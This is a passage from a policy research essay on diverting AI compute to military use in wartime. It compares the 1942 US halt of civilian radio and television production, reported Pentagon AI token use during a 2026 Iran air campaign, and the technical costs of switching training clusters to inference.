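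A short horizon alone does not determine which project to favour, because E for a new model is only its improvement over the model already in use, which may be small if the old one does the job. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official now at the security company Binary Defense, told The Cipher Brief that once models are "good enough", "the advantage shifts from model quality to speed of deployment". He also listed access to operational data, connection to command systems and willingness to use AI in real work as sources of advantage. In his view, a three-month lead in models can vanish quickly if the other side is better at using what it has.

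The Second World War offers a close parallel. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow designed an advanced system for aiming anti-aircraft guns. The US Army chose a simpler one from Bell Laboratories because it would be available sooner, as The New York Review of Books' *Norbert Wiener* recounts. Neither system was accurate enough to shoot down aircraft reliably. From 1944, a new fuse that set off the shell near its target made the Bell system good enough. The Army had lost little by not waiting, because the decisive improvement came from a different part of the weapon.

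Estes's argument supports favouring quick projects more than it supports taking chips from laboratories. The obstacles he describes are disorganised data, insecure facilities, unclear authority and old systems not designed for AI, and extra chips would not remove any of them. If these are the real limits, a government at war would do better to send engineers to military units than to seize a training cluster, and the laboratories would lose staff rather than compute.

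Finding flaws in software is probably an exception, because a better model may find a flaw that any number of copies of its predecessor would miss. Even so, the choice can be close. Suppose a set of chips could either run more copies of the current model, raising a cyber unit's output by 15% from next week, or finish a new model that raises it by 20% starting in four months. In the 12-month war, the later gain is worth about 14% after allowing for the chance that peace comes first, slightly less than the immediate gain. But extra chips help only the unit that receives them, whereas a better model helps every unit that uses it, so finishing the new model is clearly the better choice if two units of the same size would use it.

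## How the United States stopped making civilian radios and televisions in 1942

When the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, 55 companies were making home radios, and a few of them also made television sets. Within five months, the government halted most of that production so the factories could build military equipment. Radio was a mature product, but commercial television broadcasting had begun only in July 1941. The halt is therefore a useful test of what happens to a promising new technology when a government moves its factories, materials and engineers to military work.

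### From a 25% cut to a complete stop

The government's first plan was mild. In early January 1942 the Office of Production Management, which then supervised war industry, proposed limiting radio makers to 75% of what they had produced in the first quarter of 1941. Heinl Radio Business Letter (1942), a Washington trade newsletter, put the limit at about 2.03 million sets over three months, down from 2.7 million. Officials and manufacturers thought that level of production would keep the factories running until large military radio contracts arrived in March or April.

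President Roosevelt created the War Production Board (WPB) on 16 January to run the war economy. Within days it ordered a deeper cut through a limitation order, which capped how much of a product manufacturers could make for civilians. Heinl Radio Business Letter put the cut at about 40%, while The Ration Card, a blog that retells wartime news, put it at about half in *January 24, 1942* (2015). According to the blog, the armed forces needed radios for the 185,000 planes and 120,000 tanks in Roosevelt's production targets.

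The WPB gave manufacturers three months to make this reduction. Six weeks later, on 7 March, it issued Order L-44-a, which required them to stop making radios and phonographs for civilians by 22 April.

Office for Emergency Management's *Victory* (1942), the weekly bulletin of the agencies running the war economy, reported on 28 April that the WPB's deadline for halting radio and television manufacture had fallen at midnight on 22 April. Some later chronologies put the halt on 1 April, which conflicts with this official record, and the bulletin gave no earlier date for television. Thirty of the 55 companies stopped on time, and two of the largest, RCA and Philco, had by then closed plants representing more than 80% of their production. The WPB gave the companies that had not finished between one and six more weeks, so the last of them could have kept working until early June. They were to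 make about 410,000 more sets, half of them for export to friendly countries, which equaled about 12 days of the whole industry's production at the 1941 rate.

### Why the factories converted quickly

The radio makers lost little business. When the order came, 42 of the 55 had already begun military work, according to Heinl Radio Business Letter. By late April the 32 companies that had closed all or most of their civilian production held $780 million in war contracts, 87% of the home radio industry's total, according to the Office for Emergency Management's bulletin. The whole industry therefore had about $900 million of military orders, more than three times its civilian sales in 1941. Officials expected 95% of the conversion to be complete by the end of June. They also expected production of military communication equipment to pass $125 million a month by the end of the year, nearly six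 times the home radio industry's average monthly sales in 1941.

Some companies stopped civilian production before the government ordered them to, at least six of them before 1 March. RCA's plant at Camden, New Jersey, which accounted for more than 80% of the company's output, stopped on 5 March, two days before the order. Siragusa, the president of Continental Radio & Television, told dealers that his company had used its own money to build a separate factory for Army and Navy radios in 1941, and that its main plant would convert immediately after 22 April.

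The order's contribution to this is hard to judge. R. C. Berner, who ran the WPB's radio section, said it had greatly sped up the conversion, although he was assessing his own agency's work. His explanation is plausible. Set makers could no longer produce sets or buy parts for them, so they cancelled orders with about 250 parts manufacturers, who began converting almost at once. An order that stopped a few AI laboratories from expanding could affect their suppliers of servers, networking and cooling equipment in the same way.

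The government wanted the factories more than the metal. According to Heinl Radio Business Letter, the 55 companies had about 30,000 employees in 1941, made more than 13 million sets, and used 10,500 tons of copper, 70,000 tons of steel, 2,100 tons of aluminium and 280 tons of nickel. The savings were useful but small. The WPB's April limits on new telephone equipment would save about 54,000 tons of copper a year, five times as much as home radios had used, and 70,000 tons of steel was less than a thousandth of national output. Factories and workers already skilled in radio were much harder to replace. The armed forces needed them to make aircraft and ship detection equipment, radios for planes, tanks and trucks, and small radios for individual soldiers.

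The halt also had little effect on civilians at first. Americans owned about 60 million radios, 87% of homes had at least one, and the WPB planned to let manufacturers keep making replacement parts. It ended civilian production of 349 types of radio tube, but these were duplicates, obsolete models or types that few people bought. It did not ration the remaining new sets, but price officials limited what shops could charge for them because the Office for Emergency Management had reported thousands of complaints of profiteering in radios and other household goods.

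### Other ways the government took over resources

The government used other methods in the same weeks, and some resemble the diversion of computing power more closely than the radio halt does. The *Victory* bulletin of 28 April described the four measures below. The last column gives the nearest equivalent for AI.

| Resource | What the government did in April 1942 | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
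| Home radios | Enforced the end of civilian production | Chip makers stop supplying laboratories |
| Cotton cloth | Told mills to switch 20% of the looms making denim and towels, and 40% of those making flannel, to cloth for sandbags and other military uses | Cloud companies set aside a fixed share of their chips |
| Telephone lines | Gave war and essential users first call on new lines, and told companies to put others on shared lines where necessary | Military users come first and other customers share what is left |
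| Ocean-going ships | Took possession of several hundred privately owned tankers and cargo ships | The government takes over a training cluster |

The requisition of ships is the closest match for seizing a cluster, because a ship, like an AI chip, was a finished machine in private hands that could start military work without a long conversion. The radio order stopped the manufacture of new civilian sets but left existing ones alone. A modern government that copied it would stop new chips from reaching the laboratories but leave them the chips they already had. The laboratories could continue to experiment, but their research compute would stop growing.

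The contrast between radios and cotton also suggests that an AI laboratory's experiments on its next model would lose compute first. Clothes wear out, so a complete halt in production would soon have left workers without any, and an official told the cotton mills that work clothes for bomber factories mattered as much as sandbags. Radios lasted for years, so the WPB could halt their production. In both cases it protected what civilians needed in the near future. The same reasoning would put the hospitals, banks and weapons manufacturers that already rely on the laboratory's models ahead of those experiments. Frontier scaling would then absorb most of the loss, and diversion causes the longest delay in that case.

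### Television: permission to continue, but few resources

The production halt hurt television far more than radio, because so few people owned a television. D. B. Smith, an engineer at Philco, estimated in April 1942 that there were about 5,000 receivers in New York, 400 in Philadelphia and 100 to 125 in Chicago, or roughly one for every 11,000 radios in the country. James Fly, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licensed broadcasters, had already told reporters on 9 March that the country had enough ordinary radios, "but there may be some impact on FM and television." FM, a way of broadcasting with less static, was also new and had few receivers.

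Fly wanted to protect television. He hoped a healthy industry would provide jobs after the war, and said the task was to keep it "in a vigorous condition". The Army and Navy also opposed shelving it completely, according to Variety's *No Television Mothballs* (1942), though they doubted it would produce anything useful during the war. Their support meant little in practice, since the officers most interested in television were too busy with other problems to follow the experiments closely.

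Television companies tried to show that their work helped the war effort. RCA televised civil defence lectures to about 50,000 people in New York, and Heinl Radio Business Letter reported that every police station in the city had a receiver for training air-raid wardens. At an FCC conference on 9 April, others dismissed this argument because television reached only a few areas and hardly anyone had a set.

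Broadcasting's *Easing of Rigid Video Rules During War Period Is Urged* (1942) describes the conference, which had to decide whether television should continue at all. Each station had to broadcast at least 15 hours a week. General Electric was willing to keep to this minimum. Philco called television vital to the postwar economy but wanted fewer hours and a looser schedule. Allen DuMont, who was building stations in New York and Washington, wanted experiments to go on but doubted that they could expand much. RCA's spokesman wanted to continue television only if it mattered to national defence, and otherwise to shut it down until peace. Several others wanted to suspend operations because they could not get materials.

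Adrian Murphy, television director of the broadcasting network CBS, said that if television was to continue, the government should declare it essential to the war, because otherwise the draft and other war work would take its engineers. Television engineers were in demand for radar work because both technologies use cathode-ray tubes, which draw images with a beam of electrons, and circuits that handle very short electrical pulses.

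Radio stations were already losing their technicians to the draft. The FCC had lowered its standards for transmitter engineers several weeks earlier, but an industry group complained that there were still too few qualified people. The group proposed a temporary class of operators who would not have to pass the full government examination. Employers were also competing for scientists. That March, the Farnsworth Television & Radio Corporation advertised in Radio Retailing (1942) for engineers and physicists, offering immediate work on its current projects and a chance to qualify for senior jobs after the war.

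Television stations also had low priority for materials. The WPB gave each buyer a preference rating, which decided whose orders suppliers filled first. Television stations could get at most an A-10 rating, the same as ordinary radio stations. From 15 May, this was the lowest rating at which suppliers could deliver most iron and steel. A new WPB ban on construction projects costing more than $5,000 also threatened to block unfinished stations.

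The FCC reduced the required broadcasting time from 15 hours a week to 4 for the rest of the war, but did not declare television essential. Chronologies usually date the decision to 13 April, but *Broadcasting*'s issue of that day reported that the FCC was still collecting progress reports from the stations before settling its policy, so the decision may have come somewhat later. CBS had already begun to cut its schedule. It ended *World This Week*, one of the earliest television news programmes, on 10 April, and *America at War* on 20 May.

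Stations thus kept their licences and the right to experiment, but lost most of what they needed to expand. A wartime government could likewise declare support for frontier AI while the laboratories lost engineers, electricity and new chips to other users. Only an exemption covering those resources would protect frontier scaling.

### How long television lost

The ban on civilian radio and television production lasted until 1 October 1945, a month after Japan's formal surrender and a little over 41 months after 22 April 1942. The earlier formula for a partial loss of compute gives no fixed delay when a government withholds all compute, because each month of the ban then adds a month of delay.

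Measured by production, the delay seems slightly longer, at about four years. American manufacturers made only several thousand television sets in 1946, roughly as many as were in use in the three cities in Smith's estimate. This put the industry about where it had been in the spring of 1942. Part of the extra delay was probably the time factories needed to return to civilian work.

Annual television production then recovered very quickly, reaching about 7 million sets in 1950, roughly a thousand times the 1946 figure. When production grows that fast, a delay of a few years looks enormous at any given moment, because a country three years behind has only a tiny fraction of the sets it would otherwise have had. Buyers still got their televisions once the factories were free, but the war had delayed them, and the industry could make up the lost time only by growing faster than it would have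 in peacetime.

The war perhaps delayed television sales by two to four years. Four years is probably an upper estimate, because television was already struggling before the halt. In March 1942 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices misleading advertising, ordered a Chicago training school to stop claiming that millions of homes would soon want televisions. FTC officials said that "delay after delay" had already held up commercial television and that the war would add more. O. H. Caldwell, the editor of *Radio Retailing*, thought television had been ready earlier and complained that it had not received permission to go ahead. The industry had about 5,500 sets in its main cities after nine months of commercial broadcasting, so it might have grown slowly in 1942 and 1943 even in peacetime.

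The war delayed television technology less than it delayed the market. In May 1944 the NBC network sent a comedy programme from New York to the Philco station in Philadelphia through an automatic radio relay, because the war had made the coaxial cable between the cities unavailable. Coaxial cable can carry hundreds of telephone calls at once, or a television picture. Shortly before the radio halt, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company had opened its first regular commercial coaxial line, which ran 200 miles from Minneapolis to Stevens Point, Wisconsin. The company needed such cables for telephone traffic regardless of television. In December 1945 a coaxial cable carried television pictures of the Army–Navy football game about 90 miles from Philadelphia to New York. The FCC was also planning for peace, and in 1944 it raised the number of television stations one company could own from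 three to five.

An AI laboratory could benefit from similar spillovers if the armed forces paid for larger data centres, better networking or more reliable software agents during a war and the laboratory took them over afterwards. It would then have lost less technical knowledge than the delay in releasing new models suggested. Television offers only modest support for this, since its engineers had radio relays and coaxial cable to build on but few viewers and few new stations until the ban ended.

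### Where the comparison fails

The United States stopped civilian radio production because military demand was exceptionally high. At the peak of the Second World War, the government put about two fifths of national output into the war. A regional war would leave far more resources for everyone else, and the armed forces could probably buy most of the compute they needed. Even in 1942, the government first planned to cut radio production by only a quarter, then moved to a complete stop after it had set much larger military targets. That change happened quickly, so a mild first order does not rule out a much stricter one soon after.

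Finished radios also used no more factory capacity, so a family could listen for years while the workers who had built its set made radar. An AI model, by contrast, uses chip time for every answer. Even if a laboratory stopped all training, the armed forces and its customers could still compete for the same chips. But chips do not need months of conversion, as the factories did, so diversion could begin and end sooner.

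Competition between countries was weaker in television than it is in AI. The war also disrupted broadcasting in Europe, so the American pause did not let a foreign rival take over the market. In a similar pause, American AI laboratories could fall behind Chinese ones, especially if China was not fighting.

The largest difference is how useful the new technology could be to the armed forces. Television sets used tubes, metal and factory space that were needed for weapons, and the Army and Navy expected to get little from television before the war ended. Stopping production therefore deprived commanders of almost nothing they could have used in 1942. A halt to frontier AI training could deprive the armed forces of a better tool during the war, if the Pentagon meets its 30-day target for putting new models into use.

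## How much AI computing the 2026 Iran war used

The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026 under the name Operation Epic Fury, directly tests the diversion argument's second premise, that armed forces at war need a great deal of compute. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to CSIS, that was ten times what they could manage before they had Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

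### From sensor data to a target list

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes how military staff plan strikes. A commander first asks for options. Intelligence officers build a database of thousands of possible targets from satellite images and intercepted signals, and list places that pilots must not hit, such as schools. A weapons specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences of each strike. Other officers turn the result into a war plan and then into orders for particular units. Maven speeds up several of these stages, though American policy still requires people to select every target.

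At Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown. Maven proposes targets by comparing detections from its image-recognition models with military databases and public information. It then suggests a weapon for each target and helps assess the damage afterwards. According to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that commanders now get new satellite images in minutes instead of hours, with possible targets already marked.

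Accounts differ on what the language model adds. Klare writes that since late 2024, when Palantir combined Maven with Anthropic's Claude, commanders have been able to request lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers and have the system rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Defense One's article on Claude argues that the model coordinates Maven's other parts and makes them simpler to use, but does not recommend targets itself. The software for combining data and assessing damage is older than any language model. Both accounts could be true if an officer types a request in English, Claude passes it to Maven's other tools, and those tools supply the detections and scores. This would use far fewer tokens than having the language model analyze the raw images.

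Computing probably did not limit the number of strikes. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026) reports that the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, claims Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. At that rate it could have produced all 13,000 in 13 hours. The campaign took 38 days because aircraft, munitions and human checks were slower. Stanley said the war had shown the Pentagon needed a better way to plan operations around its munitions stocks for the next 90 days.

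On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. A preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a base. Image models could check every listed site against recent imagery, so a more careful campaign might have used more computing.

### The Pentagon's token figures

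The most quoted measure of the war's AI use is 20 billion tokens a day. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense, in *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, that daily usage had reached about that level "at one point", so the figure is a peak and the average was lower. Later reports left this out. For example, a WIRED article reposted in Slashdot's *The Army Is Burning Through Its AI Tokens* gave 20 billion as the daily rate for the whole 38 days.

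Breaking Defense presents the figure as Maven usage, although the line beneath its headline attributes it to Defense Department users in general. The spokesperson also said peak daily usage rose 4,425%, which puts the earlier peak at about 440 million tokens. By another measure, which the article does not define, usage rose only 38% on unclassified networks and 89% on classified ones. If that measure counted users or sessions, most of the increase in tokens came from each user processing much more text with the models.

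Breaking Defense also wrongly describes tokens as individual mathematical operations. A large model performs an enormous number of operations to process each token, and a single H100 chip can do 20 billion operations in about 20 millionths of a second.

Stanley gave a much lower figure, 894 million tokens a day, in a conference speech, DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* reported. He was counting only "agentic workflows", the work of AI agents, so an officer asking a chatbot one question or having it summarise a report would not add to the total. Stanley did not say whether the figure was an average or a peak.

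In a June court filing, Stanley gave another figure. According to Air Force Times, he stated that Maven users processed nearly 2 billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, equivalent to up to 6 million pages of text. This leaves out the secret and unclassified networks, and he wrote it after the 38-day campaign. The filing supported the government's effort to protect the power supply of SpaceXAI, then called xAI, so Stanley had a reason to stress how much the military relied on the company's Grok model. He credited Grok with helping American forces hit 2,000 targets in four days, but CSIS reported that Claude had powered Maven's language features up to that point. The whole campaign would have hit roughly 2,000 targets by then, so the number is little evidence of Grok's own share. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that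 the Pentagon has since moved Maven off Claude because of a contract dispute with Anthropic.

### The war beside Google's commercial traffic

Google's customers use far more. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google now processes nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its APIs, which let other companies' software use its models. That is about 46 trillion tokens a day.

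| Pentagon figure | Tokens a day | Google's API traffic is larger by |
|---|---|---|
| Busiest day of the campaign | 20 billion | 2,300 times |
| Maven on the top-secret network, June | Nearly 2 billion | 23,000 times |
| Agentic workflows only | 894 million | 52,000 times |

Google's customers use as many tokens in under 40 seconds as the Pentagon did on its busiest day. If every day of the campaign had matched that peak, the total would have been 760 billion tokens, or about 24 minutes of Google's current traffic.

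The ratio was smaller during the war. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) puts its API traffic in the first quarter of 2026 at about 16 billion tokens a minute, about 1,150 times the Pentagon's peak. That figure leaves out Google's own products, such as its search engine. PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever* puts the total across all products at more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month, roughly 5,000 times the Pentagon's peak.

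Google's traffic is also growing quickly, from about 22 billion to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in three months. On average, its daily traffic grew by an amount equal to the Pentagon's peak daily traffic about every three hours.

The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such totals mostly reflect computing effort and reveal little about how useful the models are. Computing effort is the relevant quantity here, but token counts measure it only roughly, because a large model needs more computing per token than a small one and writing a token usually takes more than reading one. Even if the average military token took ten times as much computing as the average Google one, Google's API traffic would still have used 230 times as much computing as the Pentagon did on its busiest day.

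Spending also suggests that the war used little AI computing compared with frontier laboratories. Tom's Hardware reports that the 2026 defence budget included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy. Of this, $1.2 billion was for supporting AI software, and most of the rest was for drones and unmanned vessels. Anthropic pays SpaceXAI $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips, according to *xAI's Colossus Cluster* by Measured AI. The Pentagon's AI software budget for the year would not cover one month of that rental. The budget line may leave out secret programmes and some cloud contracts.

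### Computing that token counts leave out

Token counts may leave out most of Maven's computing, because the image-recognition models that search satellite pictures and drone video usually produce labels and coordinates. These models are small, but they process a great deal of footage. They also account for much of the gain in speed. The unnamed official who credited language models with a fivefold gain said that image recognition had already provided a tenfold gain.

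Ordinary cloud computing is missing too. Maven runs on Amazon Web Services, according to *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. It uses cloud servers to store data, draw maps and search databases, although much of this work runs on ordinary processors that AI laboratories do not need. RUSI also lists collateral damage estimates, simulated operations and maintenance forecasts among the military uses of AI. The Defense Logistics Agency alone reports 55 models at various stages of deployment.

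The Pentagon's figures also cover only American use. NATO acquired its own version of Maven in 2025. Israel bombed Iran alongside the United States, and news organisations had reported that the Israeli military's use of commercial cloud services grew strongly after October 2023. The war as a whole therefore used more computing than the Pentagon's figures show, but nobody can work out from those figures how much more.

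### Demand in a war with a great power

A war with China or Russia would probably need much more compute. The enemy would have more ships, aircraft and launchers to track, and the fighting could spread to several regions and last for years. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanley said the Pentagon had underestimated the length of past wars and was preparing for fights of 90, 120 and 180 days. Maven has already grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 in September.

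This rough calculation assumes that all of the about 3 million American troops and defence civilians use language models as heavily as Maven's users did on the busiest day, which was 200,000 tokens each (20 billion tokens across 100,000 users). It also assumes that models which turn video into tokens process 10,000 camera feeds around the clock, and that cyber agents run continuously. The rates below for video and agents are illustrative.

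| Use | Assumption | Tokens a day | Share of Google's API traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff work | 3 million people at 200,000 tokens a day | 600 billion | 1.3% |
| Video | 10,000 feeds at 300 tokens a second | 260 billion | 0.6% |
| Cyber, smaller | 100,000 agents at 100 tokens a second | 860 billion | 1.9% |
| Cyber, larger | 1 million agents at 100 tokens a second | 8.6 trillion | 19% |

With 100,000 cyber agents, the total is about 1.7 trillion tokens a day, which is 86 times the peak of the Iran campaign but under 4% of Google's API traffic. With a million agents, the total is about 21% of that traffic.

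If a single laboratory did all this work and gave up the same share of its research compute, the delay formula gives about 10 days in the smaller case and two months in the larger one, assuming fourfold yearly growth. Both delays would be shorter if several laboratories shared the work, or if the compute came from what customers use instead of from research.

The cyber estimate matters most because the number of staff officers and cameras limits the others, whereas a cyber command can start another copy of an agent whenever it has a free chip. An agent that rereads long files at every step might also use 1,000 tokens a second instead of 100. A million such agents would use nearly twice as many tokens as all of Google's API traffic, though rereading takes less computing than a first reading. It is doubtful that a military could make good use of so many, since people would have to check the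 flaws the agents found and decide which to exploit. The second premise of the diversion argument therefore depends largely on how many cyber agents are worth running.

### Shortages that officials described

Pentagon officials said they were short of computing, even though the amounts were small by commercial standards. At the conference where he gave the 894 million figure, Stanley said that "compute is a bottleneck" and that his biggest fear had shifted from the enemy to whether the department could keep up with demand.

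In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary for research and engineering, said the Pentagon needed secure compute in particular, because it could not train a model on classified data in commercial data centres, Harper reports. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund a programme called AI Arsenal, under which contractors would run government-owned data centres. Mazol also wants computing in the regions where the United States expects to fight and in containers near the front, so even a very large training cluster in Tennessee would not meet that need.

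The US Army's shortage was different because it had used up the tokens it had bought. Its chief information officer announced unlimited tokens in May 2026, but by mid-June the pool was empty and the limits were back, according to Washington Technology (2026). TechRadar's *US Army forced to reinstate limits on AI token usage* (2026) reports that a year's package on Ask Sage, the Army's chosen AI platform, contained 100 million tokens. A thousand such packages would have covered only five days at Maven's peak rate. Washington Technology argues that this was more than a budgeting mistake, since the Army ran out because it had succeeded in getting its staff to use AI. That is a good reason to expect demand to keep rising, but a larger contract would have solved the immediate problem.

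Software restrictions also limit the military's use of AI. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems, where the official could not build agents or connect the model to email. Stanley said it could take 18 months to go from inviting proposals to getting permission to run software on the Pentagon's networks. If the department removes these obstacles, it will use many more tokens per person, so the Iran figures probably understate what the same staff would use in a later war.

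### Whether the laboratories slowed down

The leading laboratories showed no obvious sign of slowing because of the war. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.3 in April and was training its successor by the summer, according to Measured AI. In May and June, SpaceXAI agreed to rent roughly 435,000 chips to Anthropic and Google, which would have been hard to do if military work had been filling its data centres. Grok lagged behind its rivals, but in March Musk had attributed this to the company not having been built properly the first time. Google launched Omni, a video-generation model, in May. That summer it said it was "supply constrained", but attributed this to demand from developers and businesses.

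This evidence is weaker than it looks, because models released in April had largely finished training before the war and outsiders cannot see the experiments a laboratory postponed. The amounts of compute were also too small to have a visible effect. By the same formula, a laboratory that permanently gave up a thousandth of its research compute would end up only about six hours behind.

The clearest government intervention in a laboratory's computing during this period supported frontier scaling. In June the Justice Department asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit by the civil rights organisation NAACP alleging that gas turbines powering SpaceXAI's data centres lacked the required permits. Stanley argued in his filing that losing the turbines would reduce the company's capacity to train future versions of Grok and so harm the military. The NAACP's lawyers replied that the government was using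 vague security concerns to protect a wealthy company.

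## Whether a training cluster can be switched to military work

The diversion argument's third premise is that the chips that train frontier models can also run military ones. In early 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek was already switching chips between training and answering users every day. It used all its machines to serve users when daytime demand was high and moved some back to research and training at night, according to DeepSeek AI Insights' *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), which reproduces the company's account. Over one 24-hour period, its V3 and R1 models occupied 278 machines at the peak and about 227 on average, each with eight Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). A government would have the same technical task and would also have to make the site fit for secret data, which would take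 much longer.

### Stopping a run and loading a finished model

Training software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's weights and the other data needed to continue the run. Operators can save a last checkpoint, stop, and resume from the same point months later. An abrupt stop loses only the work done since the last checkpoint. If a cluster of 200,000 chips saves every hour, that is half an hour of work on average, or 100,000 chip-hours, which would cost $150,000 to $300,000 at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The larger loss is the training time given up while the cluster does other work. Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that at frontier scale each percentage point of lost time can mean days of training. Google wants its newest training chip to spend more than 97% of its time on useful work.

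Copying a finished model onto the chips is also quick. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a large model that anyone can download, has 1.6 trillion parameters and takes up about 800 gigabytes, according to *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* by SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. DeepSeek's *open infra index* describes a storage system that reads 6.6 tebibytes a second across 180 machines, so it could read out a thousand copies of V4 Pro in about two minutes. The same system stores training checkpoints and feeds DeepSeek's public service, so switching from training to serving needs no new storage.

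Software can take much longer. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports tests of V4 Pro on several kinds of chip from the day of its release. Two widely used open-source serving programs ran it on Nvidia chips that day. On AMD's MI355X it produced only one or two tokens a second for each user, and AMD's engineers needed 26 days to make it more than a hundred times faster. One of Nvidia's own programs had a worse fault. For over a week, its default settings sent V4 Pro's data to code written for smaller models, and the program kept running but produced invalid answers. Intelligence staff might not notice such a fault until they had acted on the results.

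A laboratory that runs its own model on its own cluster would avoid most of these problems because it already serves that model on similar chips. A government that wanted to run one company's model on another company's hardware might lose weeks, particularly if the model had only run on Nvidia chips and the hardware was Google's TPUs.

### What training and inference demand of the hardware

Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, so the same chips can do either, but they strain different parts of the machine. During training, each group of chips processes different text and calculates how the model's numbers should change. All the groups must then average their results before any can continue. This sends a great deal of data across the whole cluster, and *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) identifies network bandwidth as the part this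 method stresses.

*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) describes two phases of inference. The chips first read the whole question at once, which resembles training and depends mainly on how fast they can multiply. They then write the answer one token at a time, rereading the model's weights from memory for each token. V4 Pro uses about 49 billion weights per token, or about 25 gigabytes at four bits each. An Nvidia GB200 chip reads its memory at 8 terabytes a second, so if it reread those weights for each token, it could write only about 330 tokens a second and its arithmetic units would be idle most of the time.

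Servers get around this by processing many users' requests together, so that each reading of the numbers serves all of them, but each user then gets a slower reply. In SemiAnalysis' tests, a GB200 chip handled about 8,900 tokens a second, counting both input and output, when each user received 15 a second, but only about 650 when each user received 50. Work that can wait, such as translating a store of intercepted messages overnight, therefore needs far fewer chips than the same work for officers who expect immediate answers.

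*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that memory bandwidth, rather than peak arithmetic speed, determines how fast chips generate tokens. Ma and Patterson calculate that from 2012 to 2022 Nvidia's chips became 80 times faster at arithmetic but only 17 times faster at reading memory. Google responded to this gap in April 2026 with separate chips for training and inference. Vahdat says both can still run various kinds of work, so a cluster of training chips could serve answers, though less efficiently.

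The main waste in using a training cluster to serve answers is the expensive network between its racks. A copy of V4 Pro needs at least five GB200 chips to hold it, and SemiAnalysis' tests used 16 to 40 chips at a time. Even 40 chips fit in one rack of 72, where chips exchange data 18 times faster than they can with chips in other racks. Separate copies of the model do not need to communicate with each other, so the network connecting the roughly 2,800 racks in a 200,000-chip cluster would be mostly idle. This is a financial loss to whoever built the cluster, but it does not reduce the number of answers the chips can produce.

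Colossus 1, SpaceXAI's older data centre in Memphis, has switched entirely from training to inference. It contains about 220,000 Nvidia chips of three generations, and Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains that in training the fast chips had to wait for the slow ones at every step. Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean brokerage, estimated that SpaceXAI used 11% of the chips' theoretical capacity, compared with 40% or more at Meta and Google. SpaceXAI moved its training to Colossus 2 and leased all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic for inference. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reported that the capacity would come online within the month. This is good evidence that a large training cluster can serve answers within weeks. It doesn't show much about what a laboratory would lose by switching,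 because Colossus 1 trained badly and SpaceXAI has not confirmed the brokerage's figure.

### Reinforcement learning already runs on inference

The switch is smaller still during reinforcement learning, because producing the model's attempts at each task is already inference. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) collect measurements in which this takes 70%, 85% or, with long answers, over 90% of the time in each training step. Their own test gave 49% with shorter answers and 58% with longer ones. The software that produces the attempts is the same serving software that companies use for customers. To switch these chips to military work, engineers would mostly need to load a different model and send it different questions.

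Interrupting reinforcement learning loses little work too. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that one round of attempts typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a model with 32 billion parameters, so a laboratory that stops mid-round loses less than half an hour, and it can avoid even that by stopping between rounds. Reinforcement learning has also become a larger part of training. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reports that xAI, as SpaceXAI was then called, used ten times as much compute on it for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

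In training, unlike ordinary serving, each round usually has to wait for its longest attempt, so chips that finish early stand idle. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) found that doubling the chips that produce attempts made training only 1.2 to 1.3 times faster. If the relationship holds in reverse, a government that took half of those chips would make training last only 20 to 30% longer. Laboratories can recover much of the idle time by starting a new round before the last one ends, although some attempts then come from a slightly outdated version of the model. A laboratory that already does this has less idle time to make up for lost chips, so its training would slow more.

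### Making the site fit for secret data

A training cluster normally connects to the internet, and its users log in from ordinary offices. Before it could hold secret data, the operator would have to cut those connections, restrict entry to the building, inspect the equipment and get an official to approve the whole system, a step called accreditation.

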